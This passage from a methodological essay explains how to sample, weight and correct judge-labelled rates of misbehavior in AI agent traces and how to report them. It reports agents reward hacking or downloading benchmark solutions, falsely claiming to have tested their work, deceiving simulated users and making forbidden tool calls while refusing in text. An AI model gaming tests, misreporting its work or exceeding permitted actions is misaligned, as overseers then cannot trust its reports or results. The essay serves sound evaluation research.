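Mohl and colleagues recommend having people read about 75 traces, or a scanner read about 120, to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more when no violations turn up. These sizes assume that people catch 80% of violations and scanners 50%, and that somebody checks every flag, so no false positives remain. The upper bound is then roughly $3/(n \times \text{sensitivity})$, which extends the earlier rule for zero counts. They recommend about 200 traces to estimate a rate of up to 10% within 5 percentage points. To estimate a scanner's sensitivity within about 8.5 points, they recommend 100 confirmed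 cases, which means reading about 1,000 random traces if 10% contain the flaw.

All three figures assume independent traces. Mohl and colleagues suggest that this assumption may make the intervals too cautious when a benchmark's tasks are highly correlated, but when an auditor samples tasks first, correlation makes the intervals too narrow. If the 120 scanner-read traces came from 24 sampled tasks, five from each, and the intraclass correlation was 0.4, the effective sample size would be 46. Finding no violations would then rule out only rates above 13%.

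### How enrichment flatters a judge

Researchers often test a judge on a set in which about half the traces show the misbehavior, because a random set would contain too few cases. This *enrichment* can make the judge look far more trustworthy than it will be on the full pool. The table shows how a judge with 70% sensitivity and 84% specificity, the rates GPT-5.4 had for visible answers, would perform on 1,000 traces at different true rates of misbehavior.

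| True rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 80 | 81% | 43% |
| 13% | 91 | 139 | 40% | 23% |
| 4% | 28 | 154 | 15% | 18% |
| 1% | 7 | 158 | 4% | 17% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. At a true rate of 4%, there are 24 clean traces for every misbehaving one, so false alarms on even a modest share of the clean traces outnumber the correct flags. The reported rate is then more than four times the true rate, and it hardly changes when the true rate falls to 1%.

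Even an excellent judge has this problem when the behavior is very rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false when the true rate is also 0.1%.

A judge's errors can also make a reported rate too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which false alarms and missed cases cancel. For the judge in the table, that rate is 35%. The judge overstates true rates below 35% and understates those above it.

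### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can recover the true rate. Let $r$ be the true rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the judge's sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $\mathrm{Se}$ of the misbehaving traces and $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ of the clean ones, so on average it reports

$$r^* = \mathrm{Se}\,r + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-r).$$

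Solving for $r$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat r_{RG} = \frac{r^* + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

When the judge in the table reports 18.16%, the formula gives (0.1816 − 0.16)/0.54, or 4%.

When misbehavior is rare, the estimated true rate is very sensitive to the specificity. Mohl and colleagues' 95% interval for that scanner's specificity was 82% to 86%. A reported rate of 18.16% would correspond to a true rate of 0.3% if the specificity were 82%, and 7.4% if it were 86%.

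If the judge reports a lower rate than its false alarms alone should produce, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended titles exist in a catalog, had only three labels to estimate specificity with on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero. This avoids an impossible number, but such a zero doesn't show that the behavior is absent.

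The correction also fails when $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$ is close to zero, because the judge then flags misbehaving and clean traces about equally often. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, an automatic quality check for an agent that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. It could fail a conversation only for a technical fault or a broken hard-coded rule. Its sensitivity was therefore 0 and its specificity 1, which makes the formula 0/0.

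### Using the judge as a detector

The correction can also be an inefficient use of human labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_{RG}) = \frac{\dfrac{r^*(1-r^*)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2},$$

where the judge labels $n$ traces and people check its work on $m_0$ clean and $m_1$ misbehaving ones. For rare behavior the middle term dominates, so most of the human labels should go to clean traces.

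Suppose the true rate is 4%, the judge labels every trace in a large pool, and people have time to label 200. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, of four ways to use those 200 labels.

| Use of the human labels | Judge with 70% sensitivity, 84% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's rate, using 100 misbehaving and 100 clean traces | 6.5 | 1.1 |
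| Correct the judge's rate, using 10 misbehaving and 190 clean traces | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Ignore the judge and read 200 random traces | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Use the judge as a detector and divide the reading by Neyman allocation | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The auditor would do better to ignore the weaker judge than to correct for its errors. In both columns, the judge is most useful as a detector for choosing which traces people read. The first row is even worse than it looks, because someone has to find 100 misbehaving traces.

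The correction is more attractive when an auditor can reuse a large existing set of validation labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the validation set needn't contain misbehavior at the same rate as the pool, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail when a judge grades different models. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Similarly, an agent that describes its work persuasively might fool a judge more often than another agent does.

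Fiedler's simulations favor PPI++, which starts from human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. It is related to the difference estimator described earlier, with the judge's verdict as the prediction. The coverage of its intervals stayed close to the intended 95% even with poor judges, but the method needs human labels for every model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also analyzes the Rogan-Gladen estimator for language-model judges, assuming that the judged and validation samples are independent.

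### Combining weights and label correction

Design weights correct for which traces the auditor read, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects for how the judge labeled them. Neither can do the other's job. In the four-cell example, the true rate is 4.4% in the pool and 10.75% in the sample. If the judge with 70% sensitivity and 84% specificity labeled that sample, the results would average:

| | Judge's labels as given | Labels corrected |
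|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 21.8% | 10.75% |
| With weights | 18.4% | 4.4% |

The auditor can correct the weighted rate for the judge's errors, or correct each stratum's rate and then take the weighted average. Both methods give the same answer if the judge has the same error rates in every stratum. If it misses a larger share of misbehavior in successful runs, for example, the auditor has to correct each stratum's rate using the judge's error rates for that stratum.

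The judge's error rates may need weights too. If the auditor chose validation traces by the judge's flags, as Mohl and colleagues did, the raw error rates are wrong. Correcting the weighted 18.4% with their raw sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 70% would give a rate of about −21%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the validation traces with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and weighting them the same way.

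Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, combine all of these steps to count the Texas police crash reports from 2017 to 2025 that mentioned a pregnant person involved in the crash. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of about five million reports, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of those. People who couldn't see the model's answers then read a sample that included extra borderline cases. After weighting, the model's sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 100%.

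Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the flagged reports, about 78% of which were real cases. In the full collection, about one report in a thousand was a real case. At that rate, a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as the real cases, so a tiny error in the specificity would have made the corrected count badly wrong.

To estimate how many cases the keyword search had missed, they ran the model on 499,306 random unflagged reports. The model found 45 possible cases. Human reviewers could settle 42 of these and confirmed 14. Scaling this up added about 148 missed cases, bringing the estimated total to 5,467 (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577).

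The interval comes from a single bootstrap that varied the validation labels, the model's confirmations and the sample of unflagged reports together. The validation sample contained no false positives, so resampling it would always have given a specificity of 100%. Rafe and Das instead drew the specificity from a distribution that allowed for undetected errors. Such a bootstrap can also account for clusters, as when *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers while also varying the judge's error rates.

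All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. In a separate check by Zhang, Wang and Lei, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed, so a rate corrected to match either reader would probably still be too low.

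## Samples with unknown or zero chances of selection

Design weights require that every run in the pool had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Auditors break this condition in three ways. They may leave out a whole class of runs, such as every success. They may set a quota for each group but fill it with whichever traces are easiest to open. Or they may hand-pick traces that look interesting.

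### Runs with no chance of selection

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, in which agents operated websites or desktop software. Two language models labeled every trace, and people reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. The recorded failure was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader didn't recognize it. In the other 7, the task was broken, such as a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

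Dong and colleagues set a quota of failures for each benchmark and recorded the random seed they used to shuffle the runs. But successful runs had no chance of selection, so they say their audit estimates only how often recorded failures are wrong.

That limits how well the audit can correct a benchmark score. Suppose an agent has 400 recorded passes in 1,000 runs. If 10.7% of its 600 recorded failures were really successes (the share Dong and colleagues found), about 64 more runs succeeded. The true success rate is then 46.4% if all 400 passes are genuine, but 6.4% if none are.

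Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has the opposite gap, since a later auditor may have no failed traces to read. Submitters to its 2.0 leaderboard have to supply traces only for passing runs. After the Terminal-Bench team found agents that had downloaded solutions from the internet, it announced that an AI judge would review every passing run submitted. A pass obtained by reward hacking will score zero.

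Reviewing only the passing runs is enough for a leaderboard, because only passes raise the score. It can also be enough for a per-run rate of reward hacking. The Terminal-Bench team defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to resolve a task, and by that definition it can't happen in a failed run. An auditor can therefore divide the number of hacked passes by the number of all runs.

An auditor who also wants to count unsuccessful attempts needs to review failed runs as well as passing ones. In the audit by Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gamed 10 runs and passed only one of them, so a review of passing runs alone would have missed the other nine.

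### Worst-case bounds

When the misbehavior could occur in the excluded runs, an auditor can still calculate limits on the overall rate. The per-run rate is $f\,r_F + (1-f)\,r_S$, as before, where $f$ is the share of runs that failed. If the auditor has read only failures, the rate among successes, $r_S$, could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$f\,r_F \;\le\; \frac{M}{N} \;\le\; f\,r_F + (1-f).$$

If 20% of runs fail, only failures can be selected, and 35% of the failures show the misbehavior, then the lower limit on the rate across all runs is 0.2 × 35% = 7%. The upper limit, which assumes that every other run misbehaves, is 7% + 80% = 87%. The gap between the limits always equals the share of runs that had no chance of selection. Reading more failures makes the 35% more precise but does not narrow the 80-point gap.

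Claude Opus 5 passed 22 of its 97 runs. Reviewing only those 22 would have put its gaming rate between 1% and 78% of all 97 runs. The actual rate was 10.3%.

Assumptions about the unread runs can narrow the range. If successes misbehave no more often than failures, the upper limit in the first example falls from 87% to 35%. This sounds safe, but it may not be. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of language models that debate a question before answering. They found communication errors in 34.6% of successful debates and 18.4% of failed ones. (They suspect that much of this difference comes from using different annotation prompts for the two groups.)

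Reading a few random traces from the excluded group narrows the range of possible per-run rates more than most assumptions do. If the auditor also read 30 random successes and found no misbehavior, the 95% upper bound for successes would be 9.5%. If the 35% rate among failures is treated as exact, the per-run rate would then be at most 14.6%.

### Quotas filled with whatever is at hand

The quotas discussed so far set how many traces to draw at random from each group. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) treats this as *stratified sampling* and allows the sample sizes to be arbitrary instead of proportional to the sizes of the groups. In opinion polling, *quota sampling* usually means that the pollster fixes the number of people from each group but lets the interviewer choose whom to ask, instead of drawing them at random.

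American pollsters worked this way before the 1948 presidential election, when they wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. According to *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, interviewers had to question set numbers of people by residential area, sex, age, race and economic status, but were otherwise free to choose whom to interview. Statisticians now generally accept that this freedom biased the samples. Another problem was that the pollsters stopped polling two weeks before the election, as CBS News notes.

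After 1948, American pollsters stopped letting interviewers choose respondents and switched to probability-based selection. Many British pollsters were still using quotas in 1992, when the polls predicted a Labour victory but the Conservatives won by eight points.

The same thing can easily happen in a trace audit. Suppose a pool has 1,000 failed runs. The agent misbehaves in 10% of the 700 with short traces and 40% of the 300 with long ones, so the true rate is 19%. A reviewer who has to read 100 failures picks 90 short traces and 10 long ones, because short traces take less time. The expected rate in the sample is 13%. Giving each trace a weight of 10 doesn't change this rate, even though the reviewer met the quota for failures.

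Checking that a sample resembles the pool offers only limited protection. Neyman criticized the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani for using *purposive selection*, which means choosing a sample so that its averages match known averages of the population. They kept the 1921 census records of 29 of Italy's 214 districts, which together closely matched the national averages of seven variables. Brewer recounts in *The Second Controversy* that Neyman showed the districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables. Likewise, 100 hand-picked traces can match the pool's failure rate, average length and mix of domains and still have a very different rate of misbehavior.

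Such a sample also lacks a valid standard error. Neyman wrote that without randomness there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors". If selection is random and the sample is large enough, confidence intervals are valid whatever the population is like.

A sample can match the pool and still be selected at random, however. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes newer methods of *balanced sampling*, which select at random while matching known totals. Statisticians in France and elsewhere in Europe use them for business surveys. An auditor could do something similar by having a program draw random samples until one has roughly the pool's failure rate and average trace length. Simulating this procedure would give each trace's chance of selection.

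### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample average, whether or not the sample is random. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the auditor read run $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run misbehaved. The rate in the sample is the pool average of $R_i y_i$ divided by the pool average of $R_i$, which is $n/N$. Subtracting the pool's true rate leaves

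$$\text{error} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,y)}{n/N}.$$

The covariance equals the correlation between $R$ and $y$ multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{(n/N)(1-n/N)}$, so

$$\text{error} = \rho_{R,y} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_y.$$

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The correlation $\rho_{R,y}$ is positive if misbehaving runs were more likely to end up in the sample. (It is unrelated to the intraclass correlation $\rho$ used earlier.) The last factor, $\sigma_y$, measures how much runs vary, and equals $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ for a yes-or-no behavior with true rate $r$.

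Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs misbehave, a rate of 5%. An auditor reads 1,000 traces without selecting them at random and finds 80 cases, or 8%. The correlation is only 0.046, but by the formula it produces the full error of 3 percentage points (0.046 × 3 × 0.218 ≈ 0.03). The table shows the error the same correlation would produce in other situations.

| Runs in the pool | Traces read | True rate | Rate in the sample | Random sample with the same typical error |
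|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 8% | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 6% | about 450 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 15% | about 5 |

By reading half the pool, the auditor gets an estimate about as accurate as 450 random traces would give. The error is worst in the largest pool. In a random sample, the correlation between selection and misbehavior typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it shrinks as the pool grows. There is no reason to expect a reviewer's preference for odd-looking traces to shrink in the same way.

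Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 election. With a correlation that size, an estimate from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, is no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

Bias matters little once an auditor has read nearly every trace. But *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a large sample that covers well under 99% of the population.

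An auditor can use the identity to test how far a given amount of selection could move the rate of a particular behavior, but not to correct a rate, because calculating the correlation requires labels for the unread runs.

### What a model can recover

Poststratification can sometimes correct a non-random sample. In the example with short and long traces, weighting the two rates by each group's share of the failed runs gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%, which is correct. A regression model can do the same with more characteristics at once, such as the task, the date and the number of tool calls.

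This assumes that, among runs with the same recorded characteristics, those the reviewer picked misbehave as often as those the reviewer left out. The sample can't test that assumption. If the reviewer had chosen long traces that looked suspicious, and six of the ten had misbehaved instead of four, the same calculation would wrongly give 25%. Recording more characteristics makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

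The estimate depends even more on the assumption when a whole group had no chance of selection. If an auditor has read only failed runs and found misbehavior in 35% of them, a model that ignores the outcome predicts 35% for successful runs too, while a model in which only failed runs contain misbehavior predicts 0%. Both models fit the data equally well, but if 20% of runs fail, the first gives a per-run rate of 35% and the second gives 7%.

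Survey statisticians have long disagreed about how far to trust models. In the 1960s, Brewer tried to interest Morris Hansen of the US Census Bureau in them, and Hansen replied, "We don't need models." William Cochran, who wrote a standard textbook on sampling, agreed with Brewer that models had a useful but limited role.

Auditors of agent traces need statistical models less than most pollsters do. Neyman noted that it is easier to draw a random sample of cards or sheets of paper than of people who live miles apart. Traces are already files on a computer, so a random draw takes a few lines of code and avoids the problem of people refusing to answer.

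### Finding kinds of failure

Picking traces by hand makes more sense when researchers want to know what can go wrong, not how often it does.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for *silent failures*, which are code repairs that pass the available tests but leave or create a security flaw. They chose 150 of 1,236 eligible tasks in three rounds of 50. The first round covered many types of vulnerability in proportion to their frequency in one dataset. In the second, they followed up on recurring or ambiguous patterns from the first, and in the third, they looked for patterns with few examples. They say they aimed for progressive coverage of the patterns "rather than statistical representativeness".

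Seven agent frameworks attempted the tasks and produced 1,030 usable traces. Automatic checks flagged 252 of these, and reviewers confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the agent had left a dangerous function call in place, added a defense that an attacker could get around, or created a new vulnerability.

Steering the search toward gaps makes sense for this purpose. Suppose a flaw appears only in tasks that involve reading XML files. These tasks make up 2% of the pool, and the flaw occurs in 20% of them, or 0.4% of all runs. A random sample of 50 runs has an 18% chance of including the flaw, while 50 runs of XML tasks would almost certainly include it.

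But the steering also means that 170 out of 1,030, or 16.5%, doesn't estimate how common silent failures are. One of the two datasets supplied 57% of the chosen tasks but only 10% of the eligible ones, and the later rounds depended on what the researchers had already found. Searching for underrepresented patterns also distorts the mix of failures by making those patterns look more common. Bai and colleagues avoid conclusions about the wider population, although their first research question is how prevalent silent failures are.

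The debate study by Pitre and colleagues shows how many traces it can take to find rare kinds of failure. They classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates, then repeatedly drew random subsets to see how many of the error types appeared in each one.

| Traces in the subset | Specific error types found, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

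Fifty traces were enough to find all 6 broad categories and all 11 at the next level. Rare types took far more traces to find. For example, agents misread tool output or other evidence in 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a random sample of 100 would miss this type 64% of the time.

This is a reason to be careful with claims that a search has found everything. Bai and colleagues considered their coding complete when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. Even if those 100 traces had been randomly sampled, undiscovered types could together still affect up to about 3% of traces.

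Pitre and colleagues also show that a sample can be adequate for finding kinds of failure but misleading about their frequency. They built their classification entirely from failed debates with more than one round. When they also examined 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and nearly all of these errors fitted the existing types. But the error rates were very different. Agents persisted with a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

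An auditor can combine both approaches by treating the hand-picked runs as their own stratum and drawing a random sample from the rest. Suppose the auditor has 150 hand-picked runs from a pool of 10,000 and finds 60 cases in them. If a random sample of 200 from the other 9,850 runs has 4 cases, or 2%, then those 9,850 runs contain about 197 cases. The estimated total is 257 cases, a per-run rate of 2.6%. Each hand-picked case counts only once, so it can't inflate the estimate.

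### When the pool itself is arbitrary

Someone might object that there is little point in estimating a pool's rate so carefully, since a benchmark's designers choose its tasks. Different tasks could have produced a different rate, and weighting would not change that.

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) largely accept the premise. *ASSERT* is Microsoft's software for turning a written description of an audit into test conversations and a reported rate. In their main example, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 conversations with another model that played the user. The conversations covered six deceptive behaviors in four kinds of situation, with five scenarios for each combination. GPT-5.5 complied with the rules in 82% of the conversations.

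Fogliato and colleagues define this rate only for the kinds of conversation their design produces. Generating more conversations with the same design would make the estimate more precise, but it would still cover only those kinds. A situation that the design never produces can't affect the rate.

Changing the mix of situations doesn't remove this limit. Compliance ranged from 77% when the user asserted something false to 87% when the user asked for an official account, so standardizing to any other mix of the four situations would give a figure within that range. But when Fogliato and colleagues replaced Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, compliance rose above 90%. They caution that such a rise could mean better behavior or just fewer opportunities for violations.

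The objection that a pool's rate isn't automatically a forecast is correct, but sampling errors still matter in an arbitrary pool. If a company tests each version of its agent on the same benchmark, an outcome quota can hide an improvement or create a false one, even if nobody cares about the benchmark's absolute rate. The objection is a stronger argument against spending heavily on precision. Reading 4,000 random traces instead of 400 cuts the standard error by about two-thirds, but the company learns nothing about tasks outside the benchmark.

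### Claims about deployment

According to Fogliato and colleagues, a claim about deployment needs a defined target and an argument that connects the audit to that target. An auditor has to say which users and tasks the claim covers, how common each kind of task is, and why the agent would behave the same way in deployment as in the test.

The worst-case bounds apply here too. Suppose 60% of a company's work resembles the tasks in a benchmark, and the agent misbehaves in 4% of the benchmark tasks. If nothing is known about the other 40% of the work, the company's overall rate lies between 2.4% and 42.4%. Even these limits assume that the agent misbehaves at the same rate on the similar work as on the benchmark. If real users phrase requests differently or correct the agent more often, the 4% rate may not apply to that work.

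A company with records of actual use can avoid much of this by sampling from those records at random. The result describes past use, so it can still go out of date when the agent, its users or their tasks change.

Before release there are no deployment records, and an auditor may be able to support only a narrower claim, such as that an agent can delete a database. One confirmed trace is enough to show this, no matter how the auditor found it. Finding no such trace is much weaker evidence that the agent won't delete a database in deployment, because the benchmark may never have given it one it could delete.

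## What a report of a misbehavior rate should state

An auditor who has drawn and weighted a sample correctly can still mislead readers by describing it carelessly. If the auditor writes only that "11% of agent runs misbehave", readers can't tell which runs this covers, what the agents did, or whether 11% is the share of the traces read or an estimate for the whole pool. If the auditor used an outcome quota, readers also can't correct for it without the counts for each outcome.

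### The reporting standard

Eleven items would prevent the mistakes that matter most.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The pool, its size and the behavior counted | Readers apply the rate to other agents or tasks. |
| The intended rate: per run, per task, per failure or averaged over domains | Readers mistake a 40% per-failure rate for a per-run rate that is really 17%. |
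| Each selection step, in order | Readers calculate the wrong weights, for example by assuming that a cap came before the random draw. |
| Pool runs and sampled traces in each stratum | Readers can't undo a quota. |
| The cap, and how many tasks exceeded it | Readers can't tell a harmless cap from one that changed the rate tenfold. |
| Exclusions, with counts and reasons | Runs disappear from the pool unnoticed. |
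| The weights, or a statement that there are none | Readers weight the results twice, or not at all. |
| Raw and weighted rates, side by side | Nobody notices how much the answer depends on the weights. |
| The variance method and the number of tasks | Five traces from each of 60 tasks pass for 300 independent ones. |
| The judge's error rates, and how the auditor measured them | False alarms pass for misbehavior. |
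| Rates for each domain and outcome | Readers can't apply their own mix, and a change in the failure rate looks like a change in behavior. |

An auditor should state how many tasks exceeded the cap, which is easy to leave out, and what share of the pool's runs came from those tasks. In the earlier example with one task of 600 runs and forty tasks of 10, a cap of ten affected only one task in 41, but that task had 60% of the runs.

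Kirgis and colleagues recommend reporting measures of the judge's performance, such as precision, recall and accuracy, based on a balanced subset of traces. Precision (the share of flags that are correct) is higher on such a subset than in a pool with little misbehavior, so the auditor should also report specificity.

### Rewriting the careless sentence

The 11% could have come from the four-cell pool used earlier, in which an auditor read 100 traces from each combination of domain and outcome. With some invented details about tasks and readers, an honest version would be:

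> The agent falsely claimed to have tested its work in an estimated 4.4% of its 10,000 benchmark runs (95% interval 2.6% to 6.9%). Reviewers read 400 traces and found a false claim in 43 of them (10.75%). The raw percentage is higher because the sample has a larger share of failed runs and web runs than the pool.

A methods note would supply the rest:

> The pool covers 500 tasks and leaves out 230 runs that crashed before the agent's first action. A program grouped the remaining runs by domain and by recorded outcome, then drew 100 at random from each group, with no limit per task. The 400 traces came from 210 tasks. Each trace is weighted by the number of runs it represents, as listed in the table. The interval uses the stratified variance and Korn and Graubard's method for small counts. It covers sampling error for these 10,000 runs, not for new tasks. Two people read every trace, and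 a third settled the 14 disagreements. The estimate is not corrected for any labeling errors that remained.

| Group | Runs in the pool | Traces read | Runs each trace stands for | False claims found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding successes | 7,200 | 100 | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Coding failures | 1,800 | 100 | 18 | 10 | 10% |
| Web successes | 400 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Web failures | 600 | 100 | 6 | 30 | 30% |
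| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 43 | 10.75% raw, 4.4% weighted |

A reader can calculate several other rates from this table. The agent made false claims in 15% of failed runs, 2.8% of coding runs and 18.8% of web runs. The domain-averaged rate is 10.8%, which rounds to 11%, as does the raw percentage. An auditor challenged about the careless sentence could therefore claim to have meant the domain-averaged rate. Auditors can rule this out by choosing which rate to report, and recording that choice, before they read any traces.

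### The minimum data release

The table is enough for some recalculations, but not for a per-task rate or for a standard error that covers new tasks. Those require one row of data for every sampled trace:

| Trace | Task | Stratum | Inclusion probability | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | C-118 | Coding successes | 1/72 | No |
| 002 | C-301 | Coding failures | 1/18 | Yes |
| 003 | W-07 | Web successes | 1/4 | No |
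| 004 | W-31 | Web failures | 1/6 | Yes |

The auditor also needs to publish the pool totals, which are the number of runs each task has in each stratum. If each task belongs to only one domain, an auditor with 500 tasks and two possible outcomes would publish at most 1,000 numbers.

With these two files, a reader can add up the weights of the misbehaving traces and get 440 cases in 10,000 runs. The reader can also use the task codes to cluster the standard errors and the run totals to calculate a per-task rate. In this example, the inclusion probabilities can be calculated from the stratum counts. With a cap, they would differ between runs in the same stratum, so the counts alone wouldn't be enough.

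The program that draws the sample already has most of this information, so the auditor only has to save it, as Yao and colleagues did with the inclusion probabilities for *Harness-Bench*. If the selection was too complicated to calculate these probabilities with a formula, the auditor can publish the program with a list of every run's task, domain and outcome, so that readers can estimate them by simulation.

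### Publishing records instead of scores

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) argues for releasing much more than this. It recommends that researchers publish the records of their runs, which it calls *rollouts*, and the rules used to turn them into scores, because readers who have only a score can't check those rules or use the same runs to study a new question.

Their evidence includes an audit of 50 popular code repositories for testing and training AI models, many of them for agents. They checked what each one does when a run crashes, a time limit expires or a judge gives an unreadable answer. None of the repositories showed, next to the headline score, how many runs were skipped, hit an error or failed for technical reasons. In 11 cases, the code counted such failures in the score. In 31 it dropped them with no visible count, and in 9 it logged them somewhere less prominent.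 The counts add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring methods that handle failures differently.

FastChat, which runs a well-known test of chatbots, records each unreadable rating from the judge as −1 and excludes it from the average. In VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, an unreadable verdict can remove the whole task from the results.

The same habits can distort a misbehavior rate before an auditor draws any sample, because a run missing from the records can't be selected. The loss may not be random, since an agent that deletes files it shouldn't touch might crash its own run. In the rewritten example, the 230 excluded runs ended before the agent could claim anything. If they had crashed midway, the rate across all 10,230 runs could have been anywhere from 4.3% to 6.5%, even without sampling error.

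Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, of which 22 concern task success, 9 concern costs or token counts, and 6 concern timing. For example, two ways of counting cached text gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request.

The list of 37 discrepancies is weaker evidence than it looks. Masters and colleagues classify only 5 of them as the same output scored in two ways, and 4 of those are about tokens or costs. The fifth, about task success, compares two coding agents built on GPT-4o whose scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 15.6 percentage points. Most of that gap has nothing to do with reporting, since it shrank by only 2.3 points when Masters and colleagues left out runs that had submitted no solution instead of counting them as failures.

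Their re-scoring of saved outputs is more convincing. On tau-bench, using a different grader on the same records changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Saved records can also reveal misbehavior that a headline score misses. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed data from GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. Among 4,855 responses whose text was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of those, the agent refused the harmful request in writing but made the forbidden call anyway. The 20.6% is a share of the safe-text responses, not of the 17,420 runs in the released data. Rerunning the agents to learn this would have cost money, and the models and software may have changed since.

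A *rollout card* packages the records with the scoring rules and a "drops manifest", a list of the data each score used or left out. The manifest could show that an auditor read 400 of 10,000 traces. But the format has no standard field for a trace's stratum or inclusion probability, so a reader might not be able to reweight the results even with a complete card. Researchers can easily add this information, because the format accepts custom annotations on any run.

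### What existing standards ask for

Opinion pollsters have the most thorough rules on sampling. The *Disclosure Standards* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), revised in June 2026, require researchers to define the population and state whether they used probability sampling. Researchers must also describe any quotas, explain each weighting step or state that there was none, and discuss whether the margin of error allows for weighting and clustering. For studies that classify texts, the closest equivalent to a trace audit, they must explain how they sampled the material and report the number of human coders and any estimates of their agreement.

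An auditor could follow most of these rules as written, but the rules don't require raw and weighted results side by side or an inclusion probability for each unit. AAPOR also lets firms describe proprietary weighting methods in general terms, which would leave readers unable to reproduce a rate. Polls rarely interview the same person many times, so the rules have no equivalent of a cap on runs per task.

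Guidance for AI evaluations covers keeping and sharing traces more than choosing them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published by the US standards agency NIST, encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that others can find problems. Public logs let people check how much the SWE-bench leaderboard had been affected after they discovered that agents could look up solutions in the tasks' code history. Evaluators who need to keep some tasks secret can share data on "a representative subset of tasks", and those who can't share transcripts can describe their test settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. CAISI doesn't ask for selection probabilities or explain how to choose a representative subset.

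NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to label each run as a debugging, development or final run. Those labels would help an auditor define the pool. The network also recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". This is a good way to find bugs, but a rate calculated from such a sample would overstate any misbehavior concentrated in failures. The guide has no rule for reporting how evaluators chose the transcripts they read. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

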